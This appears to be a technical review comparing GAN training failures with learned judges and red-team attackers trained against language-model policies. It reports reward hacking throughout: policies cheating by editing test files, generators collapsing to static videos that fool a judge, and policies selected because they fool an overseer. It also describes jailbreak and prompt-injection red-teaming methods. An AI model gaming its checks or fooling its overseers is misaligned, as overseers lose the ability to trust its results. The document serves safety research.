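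No GAN was best on all four image datasets. On celebrity faces, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty averaged an FID of 30.0 (lower is better), compared with 55.0 for the original GAN with the non-saturating loss. On handwritten digits, the original GAN did better, averaging 6.8 compared with 20.3. All the GANs were extremely sensitive to their settings, and some repeated runs collapsed or failed even with the best settings found. With enough tuning, a method that was worse on average could beat a better one that was tuned less.

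Lucic and colleagues recommended comparing the whole distribution of results for a given tuning budget instead of the best score. Their comparison was limited because it used essentially one network design and gave both players the same learning rate. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about small differences between adversarially trained judges, which developers often measure in a single run.

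### Where successful training ends

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) studied what kind of point a successful run reaches. They trained GANs on a simple mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using both the non-saturating loss and the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. For each GAN, they examined the weights that had performed best during training.

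The gradients there were small, so training was close to a resting point. To check whether it was a local Nash equilibrium, Berard and colleagues calculated the largest curvatures of each player's own loss. In every case, the generator's loss clearly curved downwards in some directions, which rules out a local Nash equilibrium. The generator produced good images even though it was at a saddle point and could have lowered its loss if the discriminator had stayed still.

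Berard and colleagues then calculated the eigenvalues for both players together. Most of the end points were stable as long as both players kept learning. The researchers compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off if the saddle stood still, but if the saddle rotates fast enough, the downward slope keeps becoming an upward one before the ball can roll off.

The eigenvalues also had large imaginary parts, which indicate rotation. As a second check, Berard and colleagues drew a straight line from the starting weights to the best ones and measured the angle between this line and the players' gradients. The angles showed a mixture of attraction and rotation. The circling seen in toy examples like the Dirac-GAN and the xy game therefore also occurs outside them.

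These measurements suggest that GANs don't succeed by finding a Nash equilibrium, which fits Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof that some GAN games don't have one. The stability of the generator and discriminator as a pair seems to matter more, and it depends on the discriminator continuing to respond. This would explain why freezing the discriminator ruined the images in BigGAN and in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. Even stability may not be essential, because a few of the end points Berard and colleagues examined were unstable and performed about as well.

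The discriminator also may not be at its best response even when the generator is good. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too, so a small change to its parameters could still have improved its score. This matters to developers who plan to keep the overseer.

### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (January 2025) that a better loss could replace many of the tricks that had accumulated around GANs. Their model, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores.

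Under the ordinary loss, a generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between low and high scores, even if they cover only a few modes. Under the relativistic loss, a generated image has to look real compared with a particular real image. The discriminator then keeps a boundary near every real image, which makes it harder for the generator to neglect some of them. Pairing doesn't stop the circling, so Huang and colleagues added gradient penalties on both real and generated images. They tested the combinations on the 1,000 stacks of digits.

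| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | diverged | 693 combinations |
| relativistic | diverged | 1,000 combinations |

Huang and colleagues' proof of local convergence requires only one of the two penalties. But with a penalty only on real images, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded and training diverged early. Such a guarantee may therefore be of little use when training starts far from the equilibrium.

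Most of the improvement in image quality came from newer network designs. Huang and colleagues removed the special features of StyleGAN2 and tested the result on 256-pixel faces. The new loss improved FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern networks then lowered it to 7.05. The full StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. They credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the networks.

After longer training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, it reached 2.09, compared with 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many steps, and EDM runs its network 79 times per image, while R3GAN runs its once. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

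### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) have since scaled GANs further in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reaching an FID of 2.18 on 256-pixel ImageNet images after 60 passes through the data. Simply enlarging the networks made training less stable, so they adjusted the learning rate to each network's width. Even so, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than diffusion models.

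Developers also use adversarial training as a final stage for diffusion models, to cut the number of steps they need from many to one or a few. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes this use for video. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with a generator and a discriminator of 8 billion weights each. The resulting model produces two seconds of 1280 × 720 video in a single step, but the video's structure is less coherent than what the original model produces in 25 steps.

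Training the diffusion model directly against a discriminator led to collapse, so Lin and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the original model in one step, which gave blurry but usable results. They also needed a substitute for the gradient penalty that takes less compute. The substitute keeps the discriminator's score for a real sample close to its score for a slightly noisy copy. Even then, they used the image model saved after only 350 generator updates, because its quality later started to degrade.

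*SeedVR2* (2025) describes a one-step video restoration model that showed no mode collapse after thousands of training steps. Its developers attribute this partly to the task. The generator receives the damaged video as input, which probably leaves it less room to produce the same output every time.

In *ROAD* (October 2026), Li, You and Huang trained one-step image generators against a critic that receives images through a frozen image-recognition network. A fixed random transformation mixes that network's features before they reach the critic's trainable part. Image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly deteriorated. The critic kept separating real from generated images by a wide margin throughout, so its scores did not reveal the decline.

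When researchers took checkpoints of the critic and replaced the random mixture with a new one, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0, so the critic's skill was specific to the mixture it had trained with. Simple classifiers trained on the mixed features were worse at telling real from generated images with the original mixture than with a new one, especially on features from the network's early layers. The generator had apparently removed the differences that the critic could detect most easily and left others in place.

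To fix this, they drew a new mixture every 5,000 steps, which improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Distorting the images, the usual remedy for a memorising discriminator, improved it only to 14.38. With a stronger gradient penalty as well, the one-step generator reached 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the multi-step diffusion model it started from.

### Which failures carry over to an overseer

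| Failure in GANs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| mode collapse | Partly. One good answer per prompt may be enough for a policy, but an opponent that tries only a few tricks leaves the overseer untrained on the rest. |
| forgetting | Yes, and it matters more if developers keep the overseer as a monitor. |
| sudden collapse | Probably, but a policy that starts writing nonsense is easy to notice. |
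| a confident critic while quality falls | Yes, and it is hard to notice if the critic is the main source of evidence. |
| sensitivity to tuning | Yes, and large models allow fewer trial runs. |
| ending away from a Nash equilibrium | Not necessarily a problem for the policy. An overseer at a saddle point, though, could still improve. |

Forgetting is also harder to prevent in some overseers. A GAN has a fixed set of real images, so its discriminator can learn what real images look like and reject everything else. A judge with a good set of reference answers can work in a similar way. An overseer that looks for misbehaviour often has no comparable set of examples covering all acceptable behaviour, so it depends more on remembering the tricks it has seen.

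GAN developers could also discard a collapsed run and lose little beyond the computation, because they could recognise the collapse from the images or FID. The same approach could backfire with an overseer. If developers train 100 policies and keep the one the overseer scores highest, they may select the policy that fools it best. They need a separate test to choose between runs and decide when to stop training, much as Brock and colleagues used Inception score and FID instead of the discriminator's output.

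## What happens when a learned judge is trained alongside the model it scores?

The groups that trained judges alongside video, music and language models also measured quality without using the judge's scores, so their results show whether output improved as those scores rose.

### A fixed judge and videos that stop moving

Su and colleagues worked with Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open model that generates video by gradually removing noise from latents, which are compressed representations of a video. A decoder then turns the finished latents into frames. The judge is a small network that takes features from inside the generator and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It scores half-finished latents directly, which avoids the computation needed to decode them.

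Su and colleagues first trained this judge on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and trained the generator to make videos the judge would score higher. The score reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, but the videos began to blur around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. They declined more slowly when the generator also kept training on real videos.

| Generator updates | Judge's score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
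|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos in which something moves. By the end, nearly three quarters of the videos were static, yet the judge's score was at its highest. Subject consistency, which measures how steady the subject looks from frame to frame, rose because a still video is perfectly steady. At update 500, the judge's average score was 0.75 for generated latents and 0.55 for real ones.

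Su and colleagues' tables both show quality falling with a fixed judge, but they differ on which aspects fall. The other table gives dynamic degree at step 500 as 67.06, almost unchanged, and imaging quality as 60.01.

Language models show a similar pattern. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing against a fixed reward model. The policies' scores kept rising, but their results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that raised the score spread to most responses, and even to the policies' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Their remedy keeps the reward model fixed and adds another language model, which periodically reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for behaviour that the reward model seems to overrate.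 This let training continue longer and improved the final results.

### Retraining the video judge

Retraining the judge on the generator's latest output did not solve the problem for Su and colleagues. They trained the generator toward a fixed score of 0.9 while the judge kept learning. Movement increased at first, then fell sharply. With a generator learning rate of 0.000005, dynamic degree, a measure of movement, was 83.72 at step 350, 70.83 at step 400 and 16.67 at step 450. With a rate of 0.000002, it was 89.67 at step 300, 77.78 at step 400 and 19.44 at step 750. The lower rate gave the judge more time to respond to each change in the generator but did not prevent the drop.

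The target score of 0.9 was probably part of the cause. The judge could barely tell real latents from generated ones and gave both about 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, and the reward kept pushing it towards higher scores even when its videos scored as well as real ones.

The full method, CoRe, replaces the fixed target with the judge's score for a real video with the same prompt and noise level. The reward stops pushing the generated latent's score up once the two scores are equal, which happened on 44% of generator updates. CoRe also pulls the generated latent's features towards those of the real video, which helps keep the output realistic if the judge's score is unreliable.

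The judge makes 5 to 10 updates for each generator update, each on newly generated latents. It needs frequent updates partly because it reads the generator's own features, which change whenever the generator does. Its training data contain three classes: generated videos, good real videos and real videos with a known fault, such as unstable motion. If s is the judge's score before conversion to the 0–1 scale, the judge minimises

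log(1 + e^(s(generated) − s(good))) + ½ · log(1 + e^(s(poor) − s(good))).

As generated videos come to resemble good real ones, the judge learns less from comparing the two, but it can still learn from comparing good real videos with poor ones. However, Su and colleagues' ablations change the generator's objective, so they don't show how much the poor videos or the extra judge updates contribute.

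Every variant in these ablations started from the same checkpoint, taken after the generator had made 100 updates towards the fixed target. After 100 more updates, 41 of the 72 test videos showed motion when training used the fixed target and 50 when it used the relative one, compared with 49 for the original model. Adding the feature anchor to the relative target raised dynamic degree, the percentage of videos that show motion, to 81.9 or 84.7, depending on the anchor's strength. The main results give 86.72 for the full method, which matches neither figure.

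These runs were short. The description of the training gives the full method 100 generator updates of its own, while the label "step 600" on its results implies 200. Including the shared start, the generator was updated 200 to 300 times in total. The slower run without anchors had collapsed by about 550 updates, but after 200 its videos still moved more than the original model's. CoRe therefore did better than the fixed target over the same small number of updates, but Su and colleagues haven't shown that it would avoid collapse in a run as long as the one that failed.

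Within that stretch, the overall score on VBench, a standard set of video tests, rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Imaging quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40 and subject consistency from 96.35 to 92.89, partly because videos with more motion are harder to keep consistent. Su and colleagues tested only one generator, with 1.3 billion weights.

### A judge combined with a checker

Damani and colleagues start the judge and the policy from the same language model. They add a layer to the judge that outputs the probability that a text is a demonstration, and they multiply the judge's score by the result of a separate check. They first train the judge alone for 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs falls below 80%.

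Half of the policy outputs in each judge update come from a buffer of recent outputs. The other half come from a second buffer, which holds a roughly uniform random sample of all outputs that have passed the check since training began. Damani and colleagues added this replay to counter cycling and forgetting.

In bug fixing, training on both the judge's score and the unit tests raised the share of working programs from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the tests alone. But the policy trained only on tests tended to rewrite whole programs, despite being prompted not to. Adding the judge kept the edits about as small as those of human programmers. When the judge's score was the only reward, the edits were also small, but the programs worked no more often than before, so the policy evidently learned the style of a human fix from the judge but not what makes a fix correct.

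A stronger language model that played no part in training preferred the policy's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Training without the judge gave a slightly higher rate, but the stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

The story experiment also produced something close to the cycling seen in small games. When the judge read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving the judge another language model's short descriptions of each story's plot, characters and style.

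In the third task, the policy had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target but could cheat by editing the test file. Policies trained on the checker alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the judge, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while the share of puzzles solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%.

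This is the clearest success among these studies, but the policy trained for only about 117 updates, making one pass through 15,000 prompts at 128 per update. Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

### A judge for live accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes a policy that plays chords to a melody without access to the upcoming notes. Fixed reward models score how well the chords fit, and a policy trained on these alone tends to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers added a judge that takes only the chords as input and estimates the probability D that they come from a collection of human music. The policy gets an extra reward of −log(1 − D).

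For the first 200 policy updates, the judge updated once every five policy updates, or 40 times in all. After that, it updated only when the reward it gave, averaged over the policy's last three updates, exceeded 1.0. A single sequence earns 1.0 when D is about 0.63, so the judge stayed frozen until the policy could usually fool it. It updated only 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates.

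| Training | Harmony | Variety | Harmony, unfamiliar melodies | Variety, unfamiliar melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of human music only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| reinforcement learning without the judge | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| reinforcement learning with the judge | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| the human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Harmony is the proportion of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. Variety is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns. The judge restored most of the variety that reinforcement learning had removed, without reducing harmony. The result held over three training runs with different random seeds, where variety on the test melodies averaged 25.5 with the judge and 20.9 without it.

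Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it above an earlier one, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. This comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because ReaLchords also trained on less data and without a bonus for varied output. The musicians didn't try the version that lacked only the judge.

One ablation shows a limit of adding a judge's reward to other rewards. When the music researchers removed their hand-written penalties, the policy began to produce malformed chord sequences, even though the reward still included the judge's score. A judge should easily recognise such sequences, since real music never contains them, but a recognised sequence loses only the judge's bonus and can still earn the other rewards. Damani and colleagues' policy likewise still had an incentive to cheat when they added the judge's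 score to the checker's instead of multiplying the two.

### A judge of reasoning

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used a judge as the policy's only reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, which here were worked solutions by people or stronger language models.

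The judge scores the reasoning itself, once at the end, every 15 tokens or at every token. It trains alone for 250 steps, then makes three updates for each of the policy's 400. Fanconi and colleagues expect that one judge update per policy update would leave the judge undertrained, with noisy rewards that the policy could exploit. The judge also trains on examples from the 50 most recent batches, and the algorithm clips extreme rewards.

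On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the frequency of scoring made a large difference to the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| imitation of the worked solutions | 70.1% |
| judge's score once at the end | 85.8% |
| judge's score every 15 tokens | 78.8% |
| judge's score at every token | 38.4% |
| reward for the correct answer, no judge | 89.0% |

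Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor result at every token to the judge's mistakes, which create more noise when every token has its own label. The judge was still useful for choosing between answers. When it picked the best of 16 answers from the policy that solved 38.4%, accuracy rose to 55.7%. An overseer can therefore contain information that its policy failed to learn.

With one score at the end, the method beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. The three gains in mathematics were each about 14 to 16 points. On medical and general-knowledge questions, the results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7, and most were within the margin of error.

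Fanconi and colleagues checked accuracy every 100 updates and kept the best checkpoint, so the figures don't show how accurate the models were at the end of training. Choosing the checkpoint also used correct answers, which the method otherwise doesn't need if it has demonstrations. Clipping made little difference. Across six settings, a smaller model solved between 52% and 58% of problems, and it solved 58% with no clipping.

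### Why some teams speed the judge up and others slow it down

These teams take opposite approaches to how often they update the judge. Su et al. and Fanconi et al. update it several times for each policy update, while Damani et al. and the music researchers pause it when it gets too far ahead. But the judge's speed relative to the policy also depends on the learning rates.

| Judge | Judge updates per policy update | Judge's learning rate divided by the policy's | Product | Judge's head start | Other rewards |
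|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| video | 5 to 10 | 1.5 | 8 to 15 | 200 steps | none |
| reasoning | 3 | 2 | 6 | 250 steps | none |
| music | 0.2, later about 0.03 | 180 | 36, later about 6 | none | harmony and rules |
| programs, stories and puzzles | at most 1 | 1 | at most 1 | 20 steps | checker |

With optimisers such as Adam, an update moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the product is a crude measure of how far the judge's weights can move per policy update. By this measure, the music judge was no slower than the reasoning judge, despite its few updates. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, and the music figures use peak learning rates, which the judge may not have reached. Still, part of the contrast between fast and slow judges comes from counting only updates. Like the timescale ratios in the theory, the products don't measure how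 close a judge was to its best response.

A head start doesn't explain the remaining differences. The video and reasoning judges had the longest head starts but still received extra updates. The music judge had no head start, yet its developers limited its training.

Limited capacity is a better explanation for the video judge. Only its small final network learns from the judge's objective, so extra updates can't make it as strong as a full language model. Its input features also change during training, so it has to keep learning just to keep up with them. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Fanconi and colleagues also gave extra updates to judges built on full language models.

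The difficulty of the judge's task is consistent with the results of all four designs. A model's outputs are often easy to tell from human ones, so a judge trained to do this can soon become too accurate to give useful rewards. The video judge had a similar task but could barely separate the two groups using the generator's features. The reasoning judge had to recognise faulty reasoning, which is harder than recognising who wrote it.

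The judge's role could explain all four designs equally well. In the video and reasoning experiments, the judge was the only source of reward, so the policy had nothing else to learn from if the judge was poor. In the other two, a checker or a set of fixed reward models still guided the policy while the judge was paused. A supporting judge mainly has to teach style or variety, so it matters less if it is out of date for a while.

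These studies can't separate the effect of how hard the judge's task is from the effect of its role in the reward, because the judges with easy tasks were also used alongside other rewards. None of the four reports an ablation that changes only the number of judge updates. A useful experiment would vary that number for one policy and judge, both with and without a separate checker. It would also train a fresh judge against frozen policies to measure how far the original judge lags behind the policy. Without that measurement, an 80% accuracy threshold doesn't show how much the judge still has to learn.

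*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a generator and a judge on a much longer schedule. The generator writes annotated arguments for use as training data, and the judge has to pick the one real example from a set of four. Each model trains for a whole stage while the other is frozen, and this repeats for three rounds. The synthetic data improved the models that later trained on it.

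It is unclear how much the judge contributed to this. In the published formulas, the judge gives all three synthetic examples in a set the same reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel the judge's reward and leave only a penalty for copying the source. If the implementation follows the formulas, the generator learned nothing from the judge.

### Unlike the demonstrations, or wrong?

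A judge that learns to recognise demonstrations penalises whatever the policy does more often than the demonstrators, whether that is misbehaviour or an improvement. For example, a judge at its best response to the policy would give a lower score to a bug fix that is clearer than any human example, because the fix is unlike the examples.

Fanconi and colleagues measured the effect of this distinction on a 3-billion-weight model. When they labelled every worked solution as good and every policy solution as bad, the policy solved 31% of the mathematics problems, and the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with correctness. When they also labelled policy solutions as good if their final answers matched the worked solutions, the policy solved 56% and the correlation rose to 0.47. Adding worked solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples raised the correlation to 0.54. The judge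 was updated the same number of times in each case, so what it learned to detect mattered a great deal even at a fixed training speed.

These labels are close to an answer key, since the worked solution to a mathematics problem normally ends in the right answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) uses correctness more directly. After each batch of policy answers, the judge learns to score a right answer above a wrong one. The right answer is one that the policy wrote and a rule-based program accepted. Another language model creates the wrong answer by rewriting the right one to reach a wrong result, and the program checks that the rewritten answer fails.

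The program is strict, which suits this purpose. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers, mostly because it couldn't read unusual formats. The judge can learn from the reliable cases and then score answers that the program can't read. The reported gain in average accuracy is small, at 0.54% for one model with 1.5 billion weights. The method also needs a task with checkable answers, so it doesn't extend easily to deception or other misbehaviour for which no such program exists.

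Demonstrations can contain misbehaviour too. In Damani and colleagues' number puzzles, 10% of the demonstrations cheated by editing the test file. Suppose the judge considers only whether an answer cheats. If the policy cheats 96% of the time, the formula for the best discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.09,

and an honest one about 0.96. If the policy cheats 10% of the time, like the demonstrators, both kinds score 0.5 and the judge gives no reason to cheat less. At 1%, a cheating answer would score 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so a judge at its best response would encourage more cheating.

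Yet the policy's cheating stayed near 1%, possibly because the second buffer kept a sample of cheating answers from around step 30 and the judge continued to train on them. Pauses in the judge's training may also have preserved what it learned then. If so, the judge was a better overseer because it lagged behind its best response to the current policy.

A longer run could have brought the cheating back up towards 10%, and the judge's scores alone would not have revealed it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can end up with a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Damani and colleagues could detect cheating because they ran every answer against an unedited copy of the test file, which neither the policy's reward nor the judge used.

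## Can a red-team model keep finding faults in a model that trains against it?

Developers who use a red-team model as the overseer want it to keep finding faults in the defender, but they also want the defender to eventually have none left. They usually measure progress by the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that make the defender do something it shouldn't. This rate falls as the defender improves, but it also falls if the red-team model stops improving.

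In the minimax formula, this rate is f(x, y), how often the current attacker y succeeds against the current defender x. Safety depends on Phi(x), the success rate of the strongest possible attacker against the same defender. Since f can't exceed Phi, a measured rate of 4% shows only that the strongest attacker would succeed at least 4% of the time.

An attacker can stall even if the defender still has faults. If an attacker trained with GRPO is rewarded only for success, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. These groups become more common as the defender gets better, so the attacker improves more slowly.

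### Testing every attacker against every defender

Developers can save checkpoints of both models throughout training, then test every saved attacker against every saved defender. The tables below describe two made-up runs. In both, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time against its current opponent at steps 100, 200 and 300.

In this run, both models make progress:

| Attacker from | Defender from step 100 | Defender from step 200 | Defender from step 300 |
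|---|---|---|---|
| step 100 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| step 200 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| step 300 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Later attackers do better against every defender, and later defenders do better against every attacker. In a run that cycles, the results look like this:

| Attacker from | Defender from step 100 | Defender from step 200 | Defender from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 100 | 40% | 10% | 70% |
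| step 200 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| step 300 | 10% | 70% | 40% |

Each attacker averages 40% across the three defenders, so none is stronger overall. The final defender resists the attacker from step 200 but has become vulnerable again to the one from step 100, as in rock-paper-scissors.

If the attacker had stalled while the defender improved, all the rows would be alike, for example 40%, 20% and 10%. But this kind of table can't show whether the final defender has faults that none of the saved attackers found. To look for such faults, developers have to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it for a long time, or try different kinds of attackers.

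### GPT‑Red

OpenAI studied how an attacker and a defender adapt to each other in controlled runs that were separate from the training of GPT‑Red. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly as the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker moved on to another. Simple strategies tended to appear early in training and more complex ones later.

A comparison of checkpoints on one task suggests that cycling did not cause the dips. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, whichever saved defender they faced. The defenders' resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily and ended higher than in runs where the attacker's weights were frozen, even when the frozen attacker could test its attacks on the defender and revise them.

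The variety of attacks depended on the opponents. Attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to settle on a few strategies. Even when the defender was trained too, attackers facing only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. An attacker facing many defenders with different strengths had to look for each one's particular weaknesses. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

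GPT‑Red started from GPT‑5.5 and trained against past OpenAI models up to and including GPT‑5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI says this is the largest documented safety training run. In a test on ten new tasks, GPT‑Red and an ordinary GPT‑5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones. GPT‑5.5 then stalled, while GPT‑Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

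In a held-out exercise based on a 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT‑Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against GPT‑5.6, the model trained on its attacks. Its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT‑5.3. GPT‑Red could query GPT‑5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes this a harder test than replaying saved attacks. The exercise also left out the other safeguards around a deployed model.

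But GPT‑Red's weights did not change in response to GPT‑5.6, which had trained on GPT‑Red's output. The defender therefore had the last move, whereas the minimax formula gives it to the overseer. OpenAI does not report training an attacker against the finished GPT‑5.6, either from scratch or starting from GPT‑Red, so the exercise doesn't show how close 4% is to Phi.

Other tests suggest that faults remained. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT‑Red's attacks and held back the stronger half. Across these stronger attacks and other held-out tasks, GPT‑5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although noisy labels made a perfect score impossible on some tests. None of the human-written attacks from the competition worked on GPT‑5.6, but people had written those against earlier models.

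### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum rewards

A defender that trains only on attacks can win by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* by including harmless requests. In their method, Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The rewards for winning and losing are zero-sum, but the attacker also earns a reward for keeping the original request's intent, and both roles earn one for using the right format.

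Liu and colleagues report that an attacker trained together with its defender produced attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a static defender. The 2025 version of the paper gave 21.8%. In that version, the attacker facing a static defender kept a high success rate, but only about half its rewrites preserved the harmful or harmless intent of the original request. Some of its success came from changing the task, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee a good red-team model.

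Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a safety contest should not be zero-sum. If the attacker earns exactly what the defender loses, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender would then learn to withstand confusion instead of deception. Their method, AdvGame, which dates from December 2025, therefore rewards the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Both players do badly if the defender writes gibberish.

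AdvGame also uses two separate models. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. Sharing weights can also weaken the attacker. The 2025 version of Self-RedTeam notes that the model sometimes refused to write attacks, and treats this as a safety feature. For a developer who needs a red-team model, it is a failure, because training the model to refuse as a defender has also made it less willing to look for faults as an overseer.

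*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model in both roles, with attack and defence rewards that always add up to 1. To counter forgetting, the method keeps replaying the attacks that the defender failed to resist, until it can handle them. But every goal used in training is harmful, so the reward doesn't penalise a defender that refuses everything.

### What the equilibrium theorems guarantee

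Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. Suppose the defender's reward is positive for a safe and helpful response, negative for a harmful one, and zero for a plain refusal. The defender could refuse every prompt and earn zero, so at equilibrium it must earn at least zero on average. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

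This argument holds only if the attacker can switch to any prompt. Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite the requests it receives, and any change to its weights also changes the defender's. The proof also assumes that the reward model measures safety correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and their experiments measure safety and diversity, not whether the attacker could still gain by changing strategy.

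In *MAGIC* (February 2026), Wen, He and colleagues proposed a sequential version of the game, in which the attacker sends a prompt and the defender then replies. Their solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender has a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that a safe fallback, such as a refusal, always earns at least zero, and prove that every response the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe. The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers only the average response to each prompt.

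The proof is that a best-replying defender uses only the responses with the highest reward, and the fallback ensures that this reward is at least zero. MAGIC's rewards satisfy the assumption, since any refusal that the judge labels safe earns at least 0.5. But the proof doesn't depend on the attacker. A defender that replies optimally to every prompt is safe however it was trained. The theorem assumes the difficult part, which is getting a neural network to reply well to prompts it has never seen.

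Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvGame has a unique Nash equilibrium. They assume that training can set the probability of every possible output directly, and they penalise each model for moving away from its starting point. They argue that the defender then has a single best mix of replies to each prompt, regardless of the attacker's strategy, and that the attacker has a single best mix of prompts given those replies.

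The first step has a gap, because the defender sees only the rewritten prompt, not the original request. Suppose the attacker can use the same ambiguous prompt for a harmful or a harmless request. The defender should usually deflect if the request is harmful 90% of the time, and usually answer if it is harmful 10% of the time. Because the best reply depends on the attacker's strategy, the two models could keep changing strategies in response to each other. Once the defender deflects the prompt, the attacker gains by using it for harmless requests, which makes answering the better reply again. AdvGame limits this by rejecting rewrites that change a request's meaning, since few prompts can be faithful to both a harmful and a harmless request.

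### A stable contest and a stalled attacker

The experiments on MAGIC come closest to testing one of these claims. Its two models take turns, with 15 updates each. Wen and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders on 320 harmful requests. The attacker improved at first, but its progress slowed as the defender adapted, and the success rates stabilised. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually reached an equilibrium.

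Their other results are more consistent with the attacker having stopped improving. On 600 harmful requests, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B model, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the defender that had trained alongside it, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time and the untrained one 10.5%. That difference is small enough to be chance, so training no longer gave the attacker any advantage against this defender.

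The defender still had many faults. In a separate test on the 320 requests, it gave harmful answers to 13.4% of them even when they weren't rewritten. Five automated attack methods succeeded on between 11% and 55%. These methods could make many attempts per request, while MAGIC's attacker made one, so their success rates aren't directly comparable to its rate. But the defender had not reached the equilibrium in the theorem, where no prompt would get a harmful response.

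Paulus and colleagues also used attack methods that were not used in training. PAIR and TAP search for readable prompts by trial and error. GCG needs access to the defender's weights and doesn't produce readable text. AdvGame's own attacker had ten attempts per request. All the defenders below started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
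| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
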